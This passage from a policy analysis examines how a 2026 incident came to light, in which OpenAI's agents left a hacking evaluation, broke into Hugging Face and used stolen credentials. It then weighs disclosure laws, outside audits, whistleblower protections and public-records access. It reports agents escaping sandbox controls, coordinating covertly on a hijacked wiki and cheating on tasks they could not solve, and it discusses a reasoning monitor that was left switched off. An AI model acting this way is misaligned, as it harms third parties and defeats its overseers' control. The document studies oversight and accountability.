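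OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on July 21 in a post that said, "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." But four days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI hadn't realised its own agent was responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement.

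OpenAI's later accounts support Reuters on this. Its August report dates the first security alert to July 19, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began and three days after Hugging Face announced it. Drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the intruder had used them, and that was how OpenAI found out. The sentence in the July 21 post was true of what OpenAI's staff saw on their own network, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its models while the attack was under way.

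A spokeswoman told Reuters that its story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when asked to describe them. One may be the date of the first contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Reuters put it at about July 20, but in Willison's timeline OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 16 whether it was affected. Another may be the date of the escape, which Reuters put at about July 9. OpenAI's own report says agents first reached the internet on May 26, so Reuters' date made the problem look smaller than it was.

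In late July, Hugging Face, the victim, was still telling the public much more about the incident than OpenAI, the company responsible. Hugging Face published a 23-page timeline, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post, as Fortune (2026) observed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the scale at about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days. OpenAI's bullet points mentioned "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed passwords or keys on other services.

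That number grew, partly because outsiders kept finding more. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) then reported activity on 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, dated the first signs of trouble at Hugging Face to May, earlier than previously reported.

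By late September OpenAI was working backwards through its records month by month, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had studied the models' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* reported METR's figures.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it added or corrected |
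|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in and reached internal data; the model was unknown |
| July 21 | OpenAI | The agents ran on OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one |
| July 25 | Reuters, from unnamed sources | OpenAI took at least a week to realise; agents had earlier left notes on how to escape |
| July 27 | Hugging Face's timeline | A detailed reconstruction from the victim's side |
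| July 28 | OpenAI | The unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for the public; the agents had also used accounts on four other services |
| August 5 | OpenAI's talk, as told by Willison | The misbehaviour began in May; OpenAI learned on July 20 that it was responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI | A team at OpenAI had noticed disallowed internet access in late May |
| August 26 | METR, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine | 1,206 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages, and more than 700 took part in the attack |
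| September 4–5 | Nightingale Collective, then OpenAI | Agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and OpenAI had kept quiet about it |
| September 17 | Reuters, in Claims Journal | Agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site from May 13 |
| September 25 | OpenAI's update | Agents had posted images supplied by users to hosting sites in at least 53 cases |
| September 30 | OpenAI's update, as reported by Duball | OpenAI had sent notices to 100 third parties |

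OpenAI sent the 100 notices to organisations whose security its models had bypassed and to those whose services the models might have slowed down or otherwise harmed, so not every notice means a break-in. Still, anyone who had read only what was published by the end of July would have badly misjudged the extent of the problem.

### Withholding and not knowing

OpenAI's omissions had at least two causes, which call for different remedies. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company knew about the wiki and said nothing for weeks. A subpoena could have revealed that episode, since staff had presumably written about it.

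In another case, OpenAI didn't know about the incident. Its agents had also misused RubyGems, a public library of software, and two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of this only after the Nightingale Collective found it. A sworn answer in August about other incidents might have left out RubyGems without anyone lying. Anthropic also found incidents of its own only when it went back through its records. The remedy is for a lab to search its logs or give outsiders enough data to do so. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, wrote in his own report that labs should release more data when their agents affect other people's systems.

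A company can also disclose only part of an event. OpenAI told Reuters that its August report had covered the events of May 13. The report mentioned the theft of a Hugging Face user's credential, but researchers said the probing they had found went further. Both accounts could be right, and an outsider would need the raw logs to check.

California's reporting law might not have helped much. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in July. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could argue either way, because the agents did get past OpenAI's controls, but during a test that asked them to hack. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had 15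 days from discovering it to file a report, which would have put the deadline in early August. The public wouldn't have seen the report anyway, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

The EU's rules have a similar gap. Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and the model mainly responsible for the intrusion was an internal prototype.

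### What only a willing company explains

OpenAI's August report contains findings that an investigator would probably not have thought to request. Fortune (2026) reported that the experts who built the hacking test suspected some of its tasks were impossible. OpenAI reviewed its results and found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident, which suggests that the models turned to cheating mainly when they were stuck. An investigator reading emails would not have found this pattern, because it took OpenAI's own researchers, with all the data, to work it out.

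OpenAI also admitted that it already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't switched it on for these tests. It estimated that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A company answering a subpoena has little reason to volunteer an estimate like that, and its lawyers would probably advise against it.

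Voluntary disclosure is also fast. OpenAI announced its involvement one day after making the connection. Alabama didn't issue its subpoena until August 20, and the technical report had been public for nearly three weeks by the time OpenAI's response was due.

It is hard to say how voluntary any of this was, because Hugging Face had already published its own account and called the FBI, and OpenAI was preparing for a possible share sale. If the agents had broken into a company that noticed nothing, OpenAI would have had much less pressure to publish anything. The wiki episode comes closest to that case, and OpenAI stayed silent about it until researchers wrote about it.

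The August report also describes the models much better than the people involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed signals. OpenAI wrote that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand its significance. The report doesn't name the team or explain whom, if anyone, the team told. Restarting the tests with reduced safeguards was an internal risk decision, but the report says only that "cybersecurity evaluations resumed" after the outage. An outsider would need internal messages or a witness to learn who made that decision and what they had been told.

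### Reviewers who come by invitation

A lab can make its account more believable by letting an outsider check it. METR and Redwood published their assessment of the July incident on the same day as OpenAI's report, after agreeing to also publish the terms of their work. METR's counts of agents and messages gave the public a sense of the incident's scale from a source other than OpenAI.

But the lab decides what such a reviewer sees. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of these failures (Blumenthal 2026). A few weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. According to Duball, one of them confirmed that they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood during the review. OpenAI said the three had mishandled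 sensitive information by not following its procedures. OpenAI's account may be accurate, and a company does need rules about who can share its secrets. Even so, the next employee in that job will probably be more careful about answering an evaluator's follow-up question.

A reviewer invited by a lab can use internal data to check the lab's own reporting, as METR did at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, estimates how much AI research there had sped up. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

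Anthropic opened its files to METR, which then publicly contradicted the company on one of the most important questions in AI safety. Few compulsory demands on a lab have produced anything as useful. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, and the company under review chose which of METR's reasons they could examine. METR at least disclosed that the redactions covered its best evidence, so readers know that the published case is weaker than the one METR saw.

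Outside review is about to become more common. On September 29 President Trump and the leading AI companies agreed to a nonbinding White House accord that includes stronger internal oversight and independent auditing. The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so an auditor could start work before knowing what standard to apply.

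The companies will hire these auditors themselves, just as they hire the accountants who check their finances. But accountants follow detailed rules and can lose their licences or be sued if they approve false accounts. AI safety has no comparable profession. In the invented release decision, an auditor who only confirmed that the system card matched the approved test result would find nothing wrong, because 57 was the true score of the second run. The auditor would need the right to see every run and to publish any disagreement that the company ignored.

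### The parts that nobody publishes

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies' disclosures on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals where its training data came from. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people were using their models. Some of the drop may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies, so it doesn't prove that every company became more secretive.

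Companies earn points on the index for disclosing information, which the researchers can't verify, so a high score doesn't mean that a company is safe, or even that its statements are true. The index is more useful for finding subjects on which almost every company is silent, because an official could cover those with a single set of 6(b) orders.

The model that did most of the damage in the July intrusion was only for use inside OpenAI, so it would never have had a system card. SB 53's quarterly summaries to the state partly provide the reporting on internal use that Charnock and colleagues recommended, but they cover only risks the lab has assessed. In June 2026, OpenAI's leaders apparently didn't know that their agents had a message board, so an honest summary for that quarter could have left it out.

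### Promises that an agency can test

The FTC or a state can start a deception case from a published safety promise. The agency picks a specific statement that would matter to customers, then demands documents showing what the company was doing and what the people who approved the statement knew at the time. It doesn't have to prove that the AI model was dangerous.

OpenAI's August post says that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The FTC or a state could check this promise by demanding a list of every such alert since August, with the times when staff received it and paused the model. If OpenAI had often let the models run for hours, investigators would see it in the logs. The post also promises "more isolated sandboxes", a promise that would be much harder to prove false.

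A deception case would still face obstacles. OpenAI could argue that it wrote the post for security specialists, or that few people choose a chatbot because of its rules for internal tests. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It gets an order that forbids the conduct, often for 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. California's attorney general has an easier case if the promise is in the company's safety framework, because SB 53 makes it unlawful to misstate compliance with that framework, even if no customer relied on it.

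The White House accord could create similar promises, since a company that advertises independent audits and then obstructs the auditor may be misleading its customers. The commitments are currently too general to test this way. OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in October that the companies "are going to have to make (the commitments) more specific".

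## What do whistleblowers reveal that demands miss?

California has told a court that its subpoenas got very little out of OpenAI. According to the California Department of Justice's complaint, by the time the state sued, the company had sent public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected security incidents. The complaint is one side's account, written to win a case. If it is roughly right, California had received no internal messages, even though it had the power to demand them. The House Democrats, who had no such power, got about as much. In their follow-up letter, which Representative Casar's office published, they note that OpenAI answered their questions by pointing to its conference talk, its blog post and reports by outside researchers.

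An employee who had read the right chat channel could have told either group more in an afternoon. An investigator has to know what to ask for, and a reluctant company can read each request narrowly. An insider already knows which meeting mattered. But insiders have seen only part of the record, and they can misunderstand it. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when he wrote his memo about Altman, yet most of his screenshots came from Murati. In the invented release decision, the biologist knows that an engineer removed the hardest questions from the test, but not whether he had a good reason.

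### Who catches corporate fraud

The best-known figures on whistleblowers come from finance. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with 17% of detections, the media and industry regulators with 13% each, auditors with 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with 7%. Employees caught about as many frauds as the auditors and the SEC combined, even though catching fraud wasn't their job, but most frauds came to light in other ways.

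In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person who spoke up lost the job, quit under pressure or ended up with very different duties. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to speak up. In health care, where someone who exposes fraud against the government can collect a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

In a later study, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Andrew Call and colleagues compared cases with and without a whistleblower. In cases with one, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies and executives paid larger penalties, and executives went to prison for longer. Part of this may be because people are more willing to risk their careers over a big fraud than a small one, and statistical adjustments can only partly rule that out.

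Internal reports seem to matter too. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that companies whose staff made more use of internal hotlines later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. Heavy use of a hotline could mean that staff expect someone to listen, even though it may look like a sign of trouble.

I would be cautious about applying these numbers to AI labs. Accounting fraud is illegal, so the employee, the regulator and the judge are all looking for the same thing. A lab's decision to accept a small chance of a serious accident may be legal, and two careful people could disagree about whether it was wrong. Dyck and colleagues also found their 216 cases through shareholder lawsuits, which usually follow a fall in the share price. A reckless model release that hasn't yet gone wrong would trigger neither,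 so nobody could collect a sample of such releases in the same way.

The incentives differ as well. An AI researcher normally can't collect a reward for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and may stand to lose millions of dollars in company shares. But many safety researchers took their jobs because they were worried about AI, and they can often find new jobs quickly. It isn't obvious which set of incentives matters more.

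### What insiders at AI labs have disclosed

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. The agreement had also forbidden people to mention that it existed, so although an investigator with subpoena power could have demanded a copy, they would first have had to suspect that there was one.

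A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because many of the risks they feared didn't involve breaking the law. They asked the companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish anyone who went public after those routes had failed. The letter gave few details about any particular model and mostly explained why such details weren't coming out.

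Leopold Aschenbrenner's disclosures were more specific. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, by Woo and Palazzolo, reported that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, who was on its safety staff, and another researcher in April 2024 for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that he had written a memo about weak protection against Chinese espionage and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said he received an official warning for sharing it, according to *OpenAI #8*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi. The main official reason for his dismissal was a different document, which he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier.

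That July the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The company had told its staff and board but not the public. OpenAI told the newspaper that Aschenbrenner's warnings to the board hadn't led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the firing, but the break-in did happen, and the public learned of it from people who had worked at OpenAI.

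Insiders can also reveal what a company decided not to publish, whereas outsiders have no way to count papers that never appeared. Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, who led a policy team at OpenAI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research.

The warnings that got the most political attention gave investigators less to use. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. Members of Congress called for new rules within days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the city council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. Lawmakers can learn from a warning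 like Coxon's that someone well informed is alarmed, but they need a date, a document or a name to draft a subpoena.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The three were Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR during its review of the July intrusion; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation of it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

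OpenAI said publicly that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, but it didn't say what information they had mishandled. It also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three gave different explanations, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, set out:

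- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, but wouldn't put in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished the job.
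- Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

In that letter, which they published on October 8, they also denied leaking concerns to the news site *The Information* about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

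The two sides contradict each other on METR. OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, while Korbak says he heard that METR was the reason. Otherwise, both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a real rule while trying to do his job, and his managers can enforce it more eagerly because they dislike what he told an outsider. OpenAI's refusal to give details isn't strong evidence either way, since employers rarely disclose personnel matters.

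An investigator could settle some of this quickly. If Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, there should be a dated request. OpenAI's internal investigation should have produced a list of what Korbak sent to METR and the rule each message broke. Korbak may also know what METR asked for and didn't get. Blumenthal's September letter cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI gave its outside reviewers data on only one week of the incident.

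The same problem had come up in January, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her objections were unrelated to the firing. They point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will notice.

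### When the danger is legal

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of the law. Suppose someone at OpenAI had noticed before July that models could get out of the test environment and told a government agency. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any federal law would have protected that person. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees.

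| Law | Status | Who it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
| New York labour law | In force | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
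| EU whistleblower directive | Applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Staff, former staff, contractors and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill in August 2026 | People who work for AI companies | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |

SB 53 also protects some reports about conduct that may be legal. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, a frontier developer can't punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. If the case reaches court and the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must meet the high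 standard of clear and convincing evidence to show that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send each person who files a report a monthly update, and share the reports every quarter with directors and senior officers, except anyone the report accuses. Luskin (2025), who criticised other parts of the law, welcomed the protection for internal reports and the duty to tell staff about their rights.

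SB 53 helps the invented biologist more than older whistleblower laws would. Her lab's published framework requires safeguards for any model that scores above 60, so releasing one that scored 66 without them could breach the framework, and therefore SB 53. She could report the release without showing that anyone was likely to die. If the framework were vaguer and set no threshold, she would have to show a catastrophic danger instead, which would be harder.

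Many of her colleagues would get less help. Amendments to the final bill removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late changes for narrowing who qualifies. An advertising engineer who happens to see the biologist's message probably doesn't count as someone responsible for safety risk.

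It can also be hard to know whether a company is covered, because SB 53 applies only to developers that have used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. In January 2026, outsiders knew of only two that had passed that threshold, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Others have probably passed it since.

SB 53 probably wouldn't protect what Korbak says OpenAI fired him for, because it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the people a covered employee can safely report a danger to. He would have had much better protection if he had taken the same concern to the attorney general's office. This is odd, because METR would understand the technical problem faster than most lawyers there.

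In Europe, the distinction between danger and illegality matters a little less. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a reckless decision may be a breach that staff can report. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for such reports in November 2025, about eight months before the EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation began to cover them. The directive also protects some people who go to the press, for instance if officials fail to act on a report or there is an imminent danger to the public. But someone who works in San Francisco for an American company would probably struggle to use these protections against it.

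The federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would close much of the gap in the United States. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has its own version of these protections. Sayidali and colleagues prefer Grassley's bill, which doesn't require the danger to reach SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would also stop companies from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

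### Facebook's slides and the states' investigation

Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook show what an insider and a compulsory demand can each contribute. Haugen, a product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left the company in 2021, and the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them that September. The most damaging story was about Instagram, which Facebook owns. The company's own researchers had written on a slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

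Facebook had some reasonable objections. The figure came from girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and it relied on their own opinions about what had made them feel worse. The company said that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the struggling girls found that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Some of the other research involved only about 40 teenagers. So the slide was good evidence that Facebook's researchers had found a possible harm, but much weaker evidence of its size.

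Haugen had the same legal problem AI staff have now, which is that the harm she reported, making teenagers unhappy, isn't a crime in itself. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC arguing that Facebook had misled its investors. A frontier lab's employee could try the same approach after the company sells shares to the public, if the danger contradicts something the company told investors.

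After Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee in October 2021, Facebook tried to discredit her by saying that she hadn't worked on the subject and had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives. Its response also pointed to a gap in her documents, which contained many research findings but much less about which executives had read the findings and what they had decided.

A bipartisan group of state attorneys general took up that part in November 2021, when it announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people. Haugen probably wasn't the only reason, since 44 attorneys general had already written to Facebook that May to oppose a version of Instagram for children. In October 2023 more than 40 states and the District of Columbia sued Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta. Much of the evidence was blacked out at first.

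Versions of the complaints with fewer redactions appeared that November. Massachusetts alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had personally rejected a proposal to ban camera filters that imitate plastic surgery, although staff had warned him that they could harm girls. The main federal complaint alleged that since 2019 Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of Instagram users under 13 and had closed only a fraction of the accounts. Meta replied that the states had quoted selectively. Still, the filter allegation links a specific decision to the person who made it, a detail that Haugen's slides mostly lacked. The states took two years to obtain that detail, and meanwhile Facebook had closed some internal discussion groups to most of its staff.

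### Turning a tip into evidence

Something similar has happened on a small scale with AI, since Alabama based one of its requests to OpenAI on what unnamed sources had told Reuters. Former insiders have also gone directly to officials. In a 2025 letter, former OpenAI employees and outside experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's restructuring, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. California was already investigating, but the signers could tell officials which of the company's promises had mattered to the people working there.

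In the invented case, a tip from the biologist would let the FTC ask for every run of one test on one model, the list of questions removed after the first run, and all messages about removing them. The tip would also help the FTC check the lab's answer. If the lab swore that it had run the test only once, the agency would know that the statement was false. But such a precise request could expose the biologist as the source.

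A subpoena can also help someone who wants to talk but has signed a confidentiality agreement. Courts generally won't let a private contract block testimony that the law compels, and most such agreements make an exception for it. A willing witness may therefore ask an investigator for what lawyers call a "friendly" subpoena. The witness can then answer under oath with much less risk that the company will sue.

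This protection covers only what the investigator asks for. A witness who volunteers an unrelated secret may still be breaking the contract. Witnesses also can't disclose the company's privileged conversations with its lawyers. Many agreements require the witness to tell the company about the subpoena before answering, which gives its lawyers time to object and lets it know who is about to testify.

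## Who gets to see what a demand uncovers?

An investigator who obtains a damaging record often can't publish it. The rules depend mostly on who sent the demand, so the same document can stay hidden for decades or reach newspapers within a year.

In the invented release decision, the testing team's internal report gives both scores, 66 and 57, and lists the questions the engineer removed. An appendix reproduces the whole test, including questions about making dangerous pathogens. The public would learn something important about the lab from the scores, but the appendix might help somebody build a weapon.

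| Route | Who reads the report first | How the public might see it | What the lab can do to stop that |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | FTC staff | The FTC sues and files it in court | Ask the judge to seal it |
| State subpoena | The attorney general's staff, and perhaps other states | A lawsuit, or in some states a records request | Claim an exemption under state law, or ask a judge to seal it |
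| Congressional subpoena | A committee's members and staff | The committee publishes it | Try to persuade the committee |
| Private lawsuit | The opposing lawyers and their experts | A lawyer files it with a motion or uses it at trial | Get a protective order, then ask the judge to seal it |

### Inside the FTC

At the FTC, an official called a custodian takes charge of the report. Under section 57b-2 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, only authorised FTC staff may examine material that the agency compelled a company to provide while investigating a possible violation, unless the company consents. Section 46(f) of the same title forbids the FTC to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

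Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company can't sue under the Act but can ask a court to overturn an agency's decision to release protected material.

The custodian may still send copies of the report to other federal agencies and to state attorneys general if they certify that they will keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement. Foreign agencies can receive some of it under tighter conditions, but the power to share it with them expires on September 30, 2027. California's attorney general could therefore read a report that OpenAI gave the FTC, if the FTC chose to share it.

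The FTC also can't cite the confidentiality rule to refuse Congress. Either chamber, or any committee or subcommittee, can ask for the report, and the FTC must immediately tell the lab about the request if the lab had marked the report confidential. Once Democrats chair House committees in January 2027, the members who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 could ask the FTC for what OpenAI and Anthropic handed over, without first fighting either company over a new subpoena.

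The public is most likely to see what the FTC obtained if the agency sues, because it can then use relevant material in court. Its rules let the lab ask for a protective order first. If the FTC settles, it normally publishes a complaint and an order but not the documents behind them. If it drops the investigation, the lab can request its originals back in writing.

These restrictions apply to the FTC's copy. The lab may publish its own copy at any time, and another investigator or a private lawyer can demand that copy separately.

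### A records request about OpenAI

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. One covers records that another statute protects, and section 57b-2 protects everything the FTC compels in an investigation, as well as documents a company hands over voluntarily to avoid a demand. The protection has no end date, so the test report would still be exempt in 2050.

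In March 2025, Wayne requested all records of the FTC's investigation of OpenAI "for anticompetitive practices", including final reports, emails and text messages (*FTC Investigation of OpenAI*, 2025). Wayne pointed out that both the FTC and Altman had already publicly acknowledged an investigation.

The FTC's *Closed FOIA Requests* (2025), a log from that December, lists the case as closed. The only reasons it gives for leaving material out are personal privacy and records not matching the request. If staff had withheld OpenAI's documents, they would normally have cited section 57b-2 or the exemption for open investigations. They may instead have read the request narrowly, since the best-known FTC investigation of OpenAI was about consumer protection rather than competition. The log doesn't record what Wayne received, but OpenAI's answers to the 2023 demand are still secret.

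The FTC has also refused to confirm or deny that certain records exist. It gave that response to a WIRED reporter who asked for its emails with Perplexity, an AI search company, and its log lists the same response to several other requests. When another person asked for the transcript of his own 2012 interview about Facebook's purchase of Instagram, the FTC cited the exemption for law enforcement proceedings.

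Requests do work for records that come from the public. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports that the news site used one to obtain about 200 complaints about xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The complaints in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) are mostly about subscriptions, lost files and privacy. One is from a person who lost thousands to a fake hotel-review job on a website that had "openai" in its address but appears to have been unrelated to the company. An outsider can use these requests to learn what ChatGPT's customers complain about, but not what OpenAI's testers told their managers.

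### Does it matter whether the lab volunteered?

If the lab had given its test report to a federal agency that has no special confidentiality statute, the main protection from public disclosure would be FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For most of the past three decades, that protection would have been stronger if the lab had volunteered the report than if the agency had compelled it.

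That difference came from a dispute over nuclear safety reports. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up an organisation to study safety at power plants. The organisation gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on the understanding that the agency wouldn't publish them. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a summary of the case that followed, explains that the reports drew on candid comments from plant employees. Critical Mass, an anti-nuclear group, wanted to read the reports.

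The D.C. Circuit ruled against the group, holding that Exemption 4 protects any commercial information that a company gives the government voluntarily and wouldn't normally release to the public. The court reasoned that if the NRC published the reports, plant staff might stop speaking freely and the industry might stop sharing what they said. Publishing a compelled document carries less of that risk, because the agency can always demand the next one, though the company may be less frank in it.

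Because the NRC had the power to demand the reports, critics of the rule feared that agencies and companies would agree to call submissions voluntary to keep them from the public. The majority replied that FOIA doesn't require an agency to use its powers to maximise what the public can read. A lab today could make a similar bargain, offering an agency its frankest internal reviews if the agency doesn't demand them. The agency might learn more than it would from a subpoena, though less of the information would reach the public.

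Compelled documents remained easier to obtain until 2019. McCarthy, Wolff and Sterling (2019) note that for nearly 50 years courts let agencies withhold commercial documents only if publication would cause substantial competitive harm. (The government could instead argue that publication would make such information harder to get in future, and after 1992 the harm test applied only to compelled submissions.) Under the harm test, the invented lab would have had to show that a rival could exploit its two scores, not just that publishing them would be embarrassing.

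The case that ended the test began when a South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country received in food stamps. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 After Supreme Court's Ruling*, the trial judge found the government's claims of competitive harm speculative and ordered it to release the data. The government decided not to appeal, so a grocers' trade group appealed instead.

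In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court sided with the grocers and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, the main change is that nobody has to show competitive harm any more. Three justices would still have required some genuine harm.

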